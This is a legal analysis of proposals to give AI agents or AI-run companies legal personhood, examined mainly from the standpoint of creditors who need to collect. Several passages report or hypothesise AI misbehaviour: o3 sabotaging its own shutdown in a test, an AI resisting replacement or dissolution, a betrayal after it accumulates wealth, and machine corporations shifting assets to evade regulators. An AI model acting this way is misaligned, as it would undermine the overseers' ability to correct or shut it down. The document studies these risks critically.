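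"Thick" identity sorts AI agents into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that penalties fall on the agent that misbehaved. The human behind an agent may be dead, abroad or broke, and even a careful one cannot foresee every decision the agent makes. The paper's comparison is a Walmart employee who kills someone. The law can make Walmart pay if it hired or supervised him carelessly, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the death by not committing the crime.

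The example of twins shows why the sorting has to follow goals. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. Suppose instead that the twins care only that one of them prospers, no matter which. Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, and will transfer her savings to Betty before a court can take them. The law should treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one. An AI agent that sends its last $15,000 to a copy just before a supplier sues is behaving like the second pair.

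A supplier with an unpaid bill needs only thin identity, that is, knowing which fund the order came from and who is behind it. Thick identity matters for preventing future unpaid bills.

### A corporation that acts by signing

The proposed solution is a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". It would own property, including the computing power its AI agents run on, and could make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would be identifiable humans, who would have to disclose their ownership when they formed it. A sale would take effect only once the new owner was on the public record, as with land in many places.

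The owner gives an AI, called the keyholder, a secret master key that lets it do anything on the corporation's behalf that the law allows. Any action that carries the corporation's digital certificate counts as the corporation's act. The keyholder can also issue narrower permissions, called tokens, to other AIs and withdraw them later. In the paper's version of the internet story, one copy may look at the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. Companies already use this kind of system to control who can do what in their workplace chat software.

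Suppose Nadia owns an algorithmic corporation that sells second-hand phones. Its keyholder gives a purchasing agent a token for orders of up to $2,000. The agent orders $1,800 of batteries, and the seller's computer checks the token against a public register and accepts the order. Even if the agent misread the stock list, the corporation owes the $1,800. It cannot argue that the agent exceeded its instructions, because in law the agent does not exist separately from the corporation. If the agent tries to order $9,000 of screens, the check fails because the order is over the limit, and the seller knows not to ship them.

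This is the most useful part of the proposal for creditors. Kavita, who lent money for the temple roof, had to inspect the damage and read the builder's estimate. Lena's trust had a $5,000 limit that sellers could not see, so an honest seller might lose their claim on the fund. Under this proposal, the seller can check the limit in a fraction of a second before shipping. The register could also show which goods a key may buy, in which markets and until what date. The technology is ordinary, since web browsers already check websites' identities against certificates billions of times a day.

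The certificate works less well for harm than for contracts. A purchasing agent has to show the certificate because the seller will insist on it. An agent that logs in to a neighbour's router with the factory password has no reason to show anything, so there may be no signed record of the act the FBI cares about. On a strict reading of the proposal, an act without the certificate is not the corporation's act. A better statute would make the corporation liable for whatever its AI agents do with its computing power and accounts, signed or not.

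Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A wholesaler can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but someone hit by a driverless car has no such choice. Some agents would also present false credentials, and some customers would prefer anonymity or choose not to check closely. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents to use a registered corporation for any significant dealings with the public, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. A milder version would begin with areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

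They are less clear about who can see the owner's name. They say ownership should be transparent, but also that the credential need not reveal the owner to the other party in ordinary dealings, just as a shop does not need to investigate a cardholder. Investigators could identify the owner later. This privacy is reasonable for someone who sends an AI agent to buy shoes, but a creditor whose debtor has been stripped of its assets needs the name without waiting for an investigation.

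### What the owner can lose

Nadia would have limited liability, at least at first. Arbel and colleagues argue that making her pay for harm she could not reasonably have prevented would not make anybody more careful, and that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents while registration is voluntary. Nadia would still be personally liable if she told the AI to do something wrongful or was negligent in creating it. Courts could also disregard the corporation if she had used it for fraud, mixed its money with hers or put too little into it. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily, and would consider unlimited liability if these rules proved too lenient on owners.

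The first reason is about deterrence and doesn't help the person who was harmed. Suppose Nadia put in $50,000, and a faulty battery does $400,000 of damage to a customer's house. If she was not at fault and there is no insurance, the customer is as badly off as the people who bought heaters from Diego's automated company. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls it "an empty formality" to make a driverless car pay for its accidents if the car owns nothing.

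Courts have also been slower to disregard a company's separate legal identity than the proposal assumes. The proposal cites *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case in New York's highest court about a man whom a taxi had run over. He alleged that the taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable. An AI agent could register ten companies in an afternoon. The proposal argues that fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But shipowners often do put each ship in its own company to limit their liability. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on the size of the capital requirement, for which the proposal gives no figure.

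### Why an AI agent would guard the money

The more ambitious claim is that fines and damages would change how the AI agents themselves behave. The argument does not require them to be conscious or afraid. The paper defines an agent as anything that reliably acts to bring about some result. Bacteria, its example, swim towards food and away from poison, though nobody thinks they are weighing their options. Nearly any result takes resources, above all computing power, since an AI cannot run without it. The corporation would hold these resources, and a court could take them. An agent that could work this out would avoid breaking the law, because losing a lawsuit would make its goal harder to reach.

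The same need for resources is supposed to produce thick identity. A keyholder that gave the master key to an AI with different goals would soon find the corporation's money spent on those goals, and no court would help, because the law recognises only the signature. In one example, a copy of Claude that has to book a flight to Istanbul controls the corporation, and a copy that has to book one to Copenhagen asks for a share of the control. The first copy might let the second book a car to the airport, and give it more power only after it had proved reliable. Corporations whose keyholders trusted the wrong AIs would run out of money and disappear. Those that survived would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals, without anyone having to count the AIs inside.

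Most of this is prediction.

| Step in the argument | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| AI agents change their plans when something costs more or stops working | People see current agents do this routinely |
| They would respond in the same way to fines and damages | An online simulation that the authors built, in which language models react to changing legal penalties |
| Keyholders would share power only with AIs that had similar goals | None from AI-run companies; an argument from how founders choose partners |
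| Badly organised corporations would fail and leave coherent ones | None from AI-run companies; an analogy with competition between human firms |
| AI agents inside a corporation would come to treat its survival as their own | None; the authors present it as a likely tendency |

The simulation is useful evidence that language models can respond to incentives, but weak evidence about an agent that has to look after a company's money for a year. Arbel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Arbel and colleagues take this as a hint that some models care about their copies. It may also show that a model's concern for its survival depends on the wording of the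 prompt, which would make that concern an unreliable basis for collecting debts.

Even an agent that responds perfectly to incentives will take too many risks if the corporation is small. Suppose a cheaper battery supplier would save Nadia's corporation $4,000, but with a 5 per cent chance of a fire that does $400,000 of damage. On average, the cheap batteries cause $20,000 of harm. The corporation can lose only its $50,000, so its average loss is $2,500, and an agent that counted only the corporation's money would buy them. An agent would refuse only if it valued the corporation's survival at more than $80,000, since 5 per cent of that is $4,000. Some agents might value it that highly, because losing the corporation would end everything they were trying to do. But a larger fund or compulsory insurance would be safer than relying on this.

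A footnote in the paper raises another difficulty. If the AI's own goals differ from Nadia's, she has no reason to let it spend money on them, and she may take all the assets as dividends and close the corporation. An AI that expects this has little to lose from a fine. The footnote suggests that an owner whose corporation was doing well might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. This makes sense as an incentive, but Nadia's suppliers would want a rule that their bills be paid before her dividends or the AI's salary.

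### Sudden betrayal and economic power

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that they treat AI systems as if they had human wants and fears. They reply that by "want" they mean only a pattern of behaviour. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the proposal depends on consciousness, but only experience can settle whether AI agents will behave this way when they control real money for a long time.

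Another objection is that an AI might behave well for years while an algorithmic corporation helped it build wealth, then turn on its owners or the public once it had enough money and power. The authors reply that an AI with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for it to do so where courts can see and seize them. They add that a legal way to accumulate wealth would make rebellion less attractive, and that other AI-run corporations would have an interest in stopping one that threatened the trade they all depended on.

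The first two replies work well for fraud and ordinary lawbreaking. They are weaker for an AI that expects its betrayal to succeed, since it would not expect a court to be able to take its assets afterwards. The hope that other corporations would intervene depends on their AIs not taking its side, but many of those AIs might run on the same model and so share its goals. The paper touches on this risk elsewhere when it suggests that governments could require AI companies to vary their training methods.

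The last objection is that successful AI-run corporations would gradually take over the economy. The reply is that if AI does much of the work, then without algorithmic corporations the profits may well go to the few companies that build the models. A government could tax algorithmic corporations and distribute the money, perhaps at a lower economic cost than taxing people, because an AI that keeps less of its earnings will not decide to work less. Humans would still have the vote, and could keep AI out of critical sectors or limit the size of corporations with a poor record.

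### Machine corporations

Relying on the vote is risky if corporations can influence how people vote. In the United States, companies can spend money on elections. Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company would inherit this power, along with the other rights that companies have won over several centuries. The corporations could then use their wealth to help defeat the taxes meant to redistribute it.

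Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose giving AI systems any rights, whether like those of humans or like those of companies. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They argue that AI systems, unlike companies, seem human and can argue for themselves, so granting them limited rights would lead to demands for more. They cite Delaware's draft law as a step in that direction. According to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, the draft law would let an AI agent's legal entity sign contracts, own property and be sued as part of a supervised pilot program.

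They call a company that only AI runs a "machine corporation". Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, summarises their main scenario. Thousands of such companies register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows decentralized autonomous organizations, and do business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges and moves whatever the regulator could reach to existing or new sister companies. People who run a competing company risk prison as well as fines if they break the law, but nobody in a machine corporation can go to prison. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent, because the evidence would be in reasoning logs that might run to billions of documents, including some that people cannot read.

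The scenario is a good argument against companies with no known owner, but a weaker one against the algorithmic corporation, which would have an owner on record and could deal with American businesses only after they had checked its registration. A group that kept moving its money offshore would struggle to buy computing power from a supplier that had to make the same check. The two proposals have much in common. Hoel and Aguirre want a national register that links every AI agent to a human supervisor, and a ban on machine corporations using the banking system.

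The two proposals differ on what the human must do. Arbel and colleagues would require a human owner, who could leave every decision to the AI. Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have a named person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers who build opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm.

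Real control could mean the power to block payments, replace the keyholder and close the business, together with a duty to use that power when complaints arrive. It cannot mean approving every order, because then there would be no point in using the AI. A human with this power and duty would be the manager of Nadia's corporation in the sense that temples and the Whanganui River have managers, and a court could enforce the duty.

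Under both proposals, people might still take money to put their names on the register, a problem that Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not solved. If Nadia pays a student $500 to be the registered owner, the student has almost nothing to lose because of limited liability. A supervisor who was personally responsible would be more reluctant, but would probably have no more money than the student. In either case, the creditors' best protection is what is in the corporation's account.

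*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that letting an AI run a company does not give the AI a right to go on existing, because the state creates companies and can dissolve them. This argument is correct about the company, but it only partly answers the fear of losing control, since the software may keep running on a server abroad with a wallet the court cannot open. If the argument about resources is right, an AI agent also has more reason to resist dissolution than any other penalty.

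Existing law can deal with some cases where the human had a part in the harm. Markovic notes that since 1 January 2026, California law has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case and find a defendant who can pay.

### Rights for the AI itself

Salib and Goldstein, two of the three people who proposed the algorithmic corporation, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs themselves, with no human owner. They have in mind systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they aim to prevent a war between those systems and humanity.

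Today an AI system is its developer's property. If a developer finds that a system shares only 40 per cent of the developer's goals, it will want to replace the system with one that shares 80 per cent. The system then has a reason to resist, which gives the developer a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the humans' listed first.

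| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI has the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, since it already expects its developer to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off would not be credible, because humans could break it later. A peace treaty would not be credible either, because after a betrayal there would be nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a new medicine. If years of such trade are worth 5 to each side, mutual peace is worth 8 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner is worth only 4. Attacking is still the best response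 to an attack, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. For this to work in the example, trade has to be worth more than 1 to each side. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade would be worth enough for a long time, because even an AI that was better than humans at everything would benefit from leaving some work to them.

They also argue that rights have to come before duties, because fines cannot deter an AI that owns nothing. They accept that AIs might use their wealth to become more dangerous, but expect the incentives for peace to be stronger. Hoel and Aguirre would regard this as the slippery slope.

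For debts, the main difference between the two plans is who can take the money out. If the AI owned its earnings, Nadia could not pay them to herself before the suppliers were paid. But somebody would still have to decide which copy of the AI owned the money and owed the debts, the problem the algorithmic corporation was supposed to solve. Nadia would also have no obvious reason to give the AI $50,000 to start with, so its first suppliers would probably ask for payment in advance.

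## Making the AI agent itself a legal person: proposals and bans

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property so that they have something to lose by attacking humans. Most proposals to make an AI system a legal person are instead meant to give victims somebody to sue when software causes harm and no human seems to be at fault. In these proposals, the AI itself would own a fund and owe the debts, without a company or trustee in between.

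No country has made an AI agent a legal person. Saudi Arabia came closest in 2017, when it gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, but Novelli, Floridi and Sartor regard that as largely symbolic in *AI as Legal Persons*. Idaho and Utah have banned legal personhood for AI.

### Europe's electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider six ways of compensating people harmed by robots, listed in paragraph 59 of its resolution. The first two were compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The third was limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund or insured jointly. The fourth was a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot. The fifth was a public register that would link each robot by number to its fund and show the limits of the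 fund's liability.

The resolution became famous for its sixth option, paragraph 59(f). Under it, the EU could eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. Parliament suggested that the status might also suit robots that deal independently with third parties.

Only the sixth option required the robot to be a legal person. A stranger could have used the register to find out what money backed a robot and how much of it they could claim, which is most of what a creditor needs to know. A company or an insurer could have owned that money. Even so, the public argument was mostly about electronic persons.

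In 2018, 156 experts from 14 countries published an open letter against making robots legal persons. They thought the European Parliament had overrated what robots could do, and argued that no existing kind of legal status would fit a robot. If its status were modelled on a human being's, it would acquire human rights. The company model would not fit because a robot has no humans behind it to direct it, and a trust would still need a human trustee.

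The points about companies and trusts describe the law correctly but are a weak reason to reject the proposal. The deity at Dakor had no humans inside it either, and the law gave it a manager. A legislature could do the same for an electronic person. But if a human manager held the robot's money and answered for it in court, the robot itself would hardly be responsible.

An expert group that the Commission appointed also rejected the idea. According to Novelli and colleagues, it recommended that people who operate high-risk AI systems should pay for harm the systems cause, whether or not the operators were at fault, and that some should have to carry insurance. An operator who failed to keep logs would have to prove they were not responsible.

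The EU has since treated AI as a product. A revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, lets people claim from the manufacturer when defective software injures them or damages their private property. It doesn't help a packaging supplier whose invoice an AI agent has left unpaid, so the supplier still has to show under contract law that a person or company owes the money.

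Novelli and colleagues expected the European debate over legal personhood for AI to stay quiet for years, partly because they saw no major technological shift coming. So far they have been right about the EU. Elsewhere, AI agents now run shops, and Argentina and Delaware are drafting laws for companies operated by software.

### The slave's fund

Supporters of electronic persons often cite the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave use for trade. Nobody could sue a slave, so an unpaid seller sued the master.

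How much the master owed depended on his part in the deal. The jurist Gaius listed the different claims in a textbook from the second century AD.

| The master's part in the deal | What the seller could recover from him |
|---|---|
| He let the slave trade with the fund | Up to the value of the fund, after deducting what the slave owed the master |
| He knew the slave was trading with the fund's goods, and they could not cover every debt | A proportionate share of the goods, with the master ranking equally with other creditors |
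| He benefited from what the slave bought | Up to the value of the benefit |
| He authorised the deal, or had put the slave in charge of a shop or ship | The whole debt |

Suppose the slave Stichus has a fund of 10,000 sesterces, all of it in trading stock. He owes a cloth merchant 12,000 and his own master 4,000. Under the first rule, the master deducts his 4,000 and the merchant gets 6,000. Under the second, the two share the fund in proportion to their claims, so the merchant gets 7,500 and the master 2,500. If the master had appointed Stichus to run his cloth shop, the merchant could recover all 12,000. A master who emptied the fund to cheat creditors was also liable for what he had taken.

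The last row of the table matters most for AI agents. A master's liability was limited when his slave traded on the slave's own account, but not when he put the slave in charge of the master's business. Diego, who set up an AI agent to sell heaters, resembles the master in the second case, and Roman law would have made him pay in full. People who cite the *peculium* in favour of capping an operator's liability tend to leave this out.

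If Diego lent his agent's fund $40,000 and the business failed, a statute that copied the rule in the first row would pay him before the suppliers. It would be better to pay the operator's own claims last.

The comparison also fails for accidents. When a slave injured somebody, the master could pay the damages or hand over the slave, whose labour had value. Someone injured by an AI agent would gain nothing from a copy of the software. Many slaves also hoped to buy their freedom with their savings, so they had a personal reason to look after the fund.

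The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has called the *peculium* a sort of "proto-limited liability company". In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, replies that legislatures can create limited funds today without borrowing from the law of slavery. He is right, though the Roman rules are still useful as a list of the ways a master could cheat a slave's creditors.

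### Limited capacity over an assigned fund

Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor describe how European law could move in roughly three stages from giving AI agents something like a *peculium* to making them legal persons.

1. The law recognises contracts that an AI system makes, provided that the system meets certain technical standards. The rights and debts still belong to its owner or user.
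2. The owner commits particular assets to the system. If there is no fraud and the owner keeps to the agreed terms, the owner's liability stops at those assets, both for contracts and for harm.
3. The system is by then the holder of the fund in all but name, and the law can recognise it as a legal person.

They would leave this to legislatures, because AI systems differ too much from existing legal persons for judges to extend the status by analogy. They also accept that a new legal person may be unnecessary, because other rules may already protect the people concerned. The right approach may differ between online trade and hospital robots.

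Diana Mocanu, a legal researcher at the University of Helsinki, endorses a limited version of legal personhood for AI in *Degrees of AI Personhood*. Sufficiently capable systems would get a restricted capacity to make transactions. These transactions would bind only the assets assigned to the system, which would also cover any compensation it owed. A system's duty of care would depend on the technical standards it had met, and its certificates would be recorded on a shared digital ledger. Mocanu adds that compulsory insurance may be needed and that the system's income would be taxable.

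Suppose Elif assigns €20,000 to a certified AI agent that books freight. It books a lorry for €8,000, and the haulier collects that from the fund. The agent then sends a load of solvent to a warehouse that is not equipped to store it, causing a fire that does €90,000 of damage. The fund has €12,000 left. If Elif has met the standards, the warehouse owner loses €78,000 unless there is insurance. Under the present rules, the owner could pursue Elif for the full €90,000 if a court held her liable.

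Certification may make such fires rarer, but the size of the fund and the insurance determine whether the warehouse owner gets paid. A statute of this kind would therefore need to set both.

The third stage matters less than it seems to. After the second stage, the €20,000 still belongs to Elif, as a slave's fund belonged to his master. If she went bankrupt, her personal creditors might take it before the haulier could. Making the AI the owner would prevent this, but so would putting the money in a company or declaring it a separate fund. Neither alternative requires deciding which copy of the software is the owner.

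### *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*

Brensing's May 2026 proposal, *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, has the same aim but abandons the idea of making the AI the legal person. Following an earlier study, Brensing attributes the failure of electronic persons in Europe to vague criteria, weak safeguards, industry opposition and a lack of practical detail. On this account, the main objections were practical and had little to do with what robots are.

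Brensing, an independent researcher who runs a project on AI rights, distinguishes moral status (what people owe to a being for its own sake) from legal agency (who can hold rights, make contracts and be liable). His proposal deals only with legal agency, which lets him avoid the question of consciousness.

He therefore needs a test that does not depend on detecting an inner life. He lists eleven kinds of observable behaviour, such as writing new tools, correcting errors and remembering past work. Three count most: setting sub-goals that no human specified, planning over long periods, and acting with real consequences that no single human directly caused. A system that does these things creates a gap in responsibility whether or not it feels anything.

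His argument for acting now depends on the possibility that software is conscious. He applies the precautionary principle, the rule in European environmental law that uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the possible harm is serious. If the law wrongly treats software as mattering for its own sake, he reasons, the result is mostly expense and complexity, but if it wrongly treats a conscious being as a tool, that being may suffer. This argument concerns moral status, which his proposal is supposed to leave aside. A creditor needs only the argument about gaps in responsibility.

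In Brensing's plan, the legal person is an ordinary limited company in Cyprus or Malta, run from day to day by the AI system. A holding company owns it and acts as its director. The holding company can veto decisions and shut the system down, and is controlled by a human with a duty of loyalty. The operating company publishes quarterly reports, undergoes yearly audits and keeps secure logs of important decisions. A breach of criminal law or of its stated purposes suspends the AI's autonomy, and the holding company takes over. Brensing reports that a pilot in Cyprus is under development.

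Brensing acknowledges the objection that two companies shield the human better than one. He answers that anyone with a claim has a named defendant, and that courts can disregard a company set up to evade its obligations. A named defendant is an advantage over a wallet whose owner cannot be found. The courts' power to disregard a company is less reassuring after *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, in which owning ten thinly insured taxi companies was not enough to make the owner personally liable.

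Brensing also says that the holding company bears ultimate liability, but ordinary company law does not make an owner pay a subsidiary's debts. The holding company would have to guarantee those debts and have money of its own to pay them.

His rule on profits makes this worse. Half of the operating company's net profit goes to research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. Suppose the company has no other assets, makes a net profit of €80,000 in its first year and gives away €40,000 under the rule. A customer who then wins a €100,000 judgment can collect only €40,000 instead of €80,000. Requiring the company to build up a reserve before giving anything away would protect creditors more than the quarterly reports would.

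### A shield for the people behind the software

The best-known case against electronic persons is *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They argue that the people who build and use AI systems would use the new status to shift liability from themselves, leaving victims to sue something that has no money and that no court could meaningfully punish.

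This has happened with a legal person unrelated to AI. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to steady the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. Its banks and brokers sued the member states, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the states did not owe the council's debts.

Novelli and colleagues note a further weakness in making AI systems legal persons. Companies can also shield their owners, but limited liability persuades people to invest in a common venture. This justification is harder to apply to an AI system, which has no group of members with a shared purpose. Somebody who puts money into a shop run by software is still an investor like any other. That is a reason to offer the investor a company, as Milei would, but it doesn't support making the software a person.

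Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but none has to, and for now none should. American statutes on electronic transactions already recognise contracts made by software without treating the software as a party. He compares a mistaken order to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer. He would require code to be traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and make operators provide financial security. If more is needed, he would allow companies for AI systems as long as the limits on their liability were visible.

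In *Responsible AI Agents*, the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl similarly argue that AI agents do not need legal personhood and should not have it. They would keep humans responsible, and they think the way programs interact with one another gives developers good opportunities to restrain an agent before it does something its user did not want.

One of supporters' two main answers is that the shield argument applies to a badly designed law. Brensing quotes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh, who say that AI agents could be legal persons only if they had assets in their own names that a court could seize. The American scholar Lawrence Solum made a related point in 1992, when he asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and suggested that it might at least buy insurance against its own breaches of duty.

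This answers the complaint that victims would get nothing. It also undermines the case for the new status, because the assets and insurance, not the status, pay the victims. It makes no difference to Elif's warehouse owner whether the €12,000 belongs to the AI or to a company.

The other answer is that existing rules depend on a human who is really in control. Brensing cites Chesterman, who wrote in 2021 that the law of agency, which makes people answerable for those who act on their behalf, helps least when an AI system acts beyond its user's control. Leibo's ownerless AI agent is the extreme case. If an AI agent is treated like a pen, its mistakes bind the person using it, but no such person exists once the agent's owner has died. Even so, a court could appoint a manager for the money. The critics are right that the software need not be the legal person, though Chesterman's "if needed"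 is too weak for agents that have outlived their owners.

### What the bans forbid

Courts are unlikely to make AI a legal person on their own. Novelli and colleagues cite a study by the law professor Nadia Banteka of how American judges decide whether an artificial entity is a legal person. Judges most often cited a basis in statute (45 per cent), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15 per cent). The second condition is circular, since an entity normally has that right because it is a legal person.

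*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts how Representative Tammy Nichols warned Idaho's legislature in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The resulting ban, in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2026), provides that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall not be granted personhood.

A second sentence protects any corporation or other business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. A company formed in 2025 is almost certainly safe from the ban too, because the sentence can sensibly be read as protecting kinds of entity rather than individual companies, and a company is not an AI system. A trust is safer still, because the trustee owns the money and is already a legal person.

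Liebman mentions an article by Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban on legal personhood for AI because it conflicts with companies that operate through AI. Such companies conflict more with the ban's spirit than with its wording. If Nadia owns an Idaho company and lets software run it, the legal person is the company, not the software. Bayern's company without members would be harder to defend, because a court could conclude that it was nothing more than the software.

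Since 1 May 2024, the Utah Code has barred courts, legislatures, local councils and rule-making bodies from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it in AI. The ban also covers land, buildings, bodies of water, plants, animals, weather and astronomical objects. The statute defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person, so a Utah court cannot treat an AI agent as owing a debt.

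The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee that it identified personhood with being human, "and that's it". But his definition mentions persons other than individuals, and its list of exclusions does not include companies. The *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal advocacy group, asked a Utah court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional. It was still law when Liebman wrote in April 2026.

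According to Liebman, a 2023 North Dakota bill, as first drafted, would have denied personhood to corporations as well as to AI, animals and governmental entities. On its face, that would have stopped the state from treating a company that runs an ordinary shop as the owner of the shop's inventory. The legislature replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill.

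Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further than Idaho or Utah in regulating what AI may do. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them legal personhood and the legal capacity to own or control property, and bar them from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. A similar bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*, would also rule out marrying an AI system. Its definition of "person" still includes every entity that state law already recognises.

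Declaring AI non-sentient has no bearing on debts. The provisions on property and company office would have more effect. Lena's trust for her bicycle shop would survive because the trust company owns the wallet, though she would be wise to make sure the trust company can block the software's payments, so nobody can say the AI controls the money. A human-owned company would survive if humans filled its offices. The algorithmic corporation might not, because its keyholder AI does much of a manager's work.

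The Ohio bill has not passed. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that legislators were unlikely to regulate AI before their December deadline. Unfinished bills lapse when the two-year session ends.

Kentucky's proposal is newer and narrower. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel would introduce a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be a shield from criminal liability. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the aim as stopping people from escaping punishment because they used AI to commit the crime. Liebman found that the supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws were religious conservatives, whereas Camuel is a Democrat. The proposal has no legal force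 yet, as the legislature's next regular session starts in January 2027.

| State | What the text forbids | Status in December 2026 | Trust with a human or corporate trustee | Human-owned company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Granting personhood to AI | In force since 2022 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Utah | Granting personhood to AI or recognising it | In force since 2024 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ohio (House Bill 469) | Personhood, property and company office for AI | Not passed | Allowed if the trustee controls the money | Allowed if humans hold the offices |
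| Kentucky | Treating AI as a person or as a shield from criminal liability, as announced | Not yet before a legislature in session | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

A careless founder could still run into these laws. In Utah, a trust deed could not make the AI agent the beneficiary, because a court could not recognise the agent's right against the trustee. Lena's deed avoids this by stating a purpose instead. A statute that made the money itself a legal person might also be challenged on the ground that a fund is an inanimate object, so a company is safer.

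The Utah ban can also hurt the people it seems to protect. Suppose Malta made AI agents legal persons, and one that owned €50,000 failed to pay a printer in Salt Lake City $9,000. An English court might recognise the agent, as one recognised the ruined temple at Pathur, but a Utah court could not. The printer would have to find a human to sue or take the claim to Malta. If Maltese law had instead made a company the owner of the €50,000, the ban would not have blocked the printer's claim.

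## One unpaid debt under each arrangement

Tomas sells cattle feed, and an AI agent runs the business for him. It buys from mills, sells to farmers and pays the bills from a cryptocurrency wallet that holds $200,000. Only the agent has the wallet's key. The agent buys a cheap batch of feed without paying for a laboratory test. The batch is toxic, and Greta, a dairy farmer, loses cows and milk worth $1,000,000.

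A seller whose feed kills cattle has usually broken the contract even if nobody was careless, so we assume that Greta's claim is valid and that the contract doesn't limit it. The business owns only the wallet. Tomas also has a house and savings worth $700,000. If he ran the business in his own name, Greta could collect up to $900,000, because the law would treat the agent as his tool.

### Six ways to hold the same $200,000

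Suppose the $200,000 were an endowment like a Hindu deity's, with Tomas as its manager. Indian courts decide whether a loan binds a deity by asking whether the deity needed it, and it is unclear how they would apply that test to a toxic delivery. If the sale did bind the endowment, Greta might be limited to collecting from its income, since courts have been reluctant to let creditors sell a deity's land and could protect the wallet similarly. The business earns $60,000 a year before it pays for accidents or precautions. Paying her from that would take nearly 17 years, and if the debt carried 6 per cent interest, it would never shrink. A court that treated the wallet as ordinary cash could give her $200,000 at once, but the business would then have nothing to trade with.

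An English trust would suit Greta best. The trustee, a licensed trust company, is the seller, so it owes her the full $1,000,000. It can recover $200,000 from the fund and bears the other $800,000 itself. But the company would probably cap its liability in every contract with a farmer. Under West Virginia's rule, if the sale contract disclosed the trust and the company was not at fault, Greta would get only $200,000, from the fund.

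If courts could arrest a wallet as they arrest a ship, they would deduct their costs from its funds and give Greta the rest. Tomas, as owner and seller, would still owe her the balance, so she could claim his house and savings, unless he had put the wallet in its own company, as shipowners often do with ships.

If a limited liability company owns the wallet, the company pays $200,000, and Tomas pays nothing unless he misused the company or was careless himself. A lawyer could be more confident of this answer than of any of the others. The company's ordinary creditors share what it has. If it also owed a mill $50,000, Greta and the mill would each get about 19 cents on the dollar, which for Greta is roughly $190,000.

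An Argentine automated company would also pay $200,000 if Congress had passed the government's bill. Whether Greta could collect more would depend on how much money backed the responsible party that the government promised in August to add. Under the rival bill in the Chamber of Deputies, Tomas might owe the balance himself if the post of responsible human had been vacant for more than 30 days. The Next Web noted in July that no jurisdiction had tested AI-run companies at scale.

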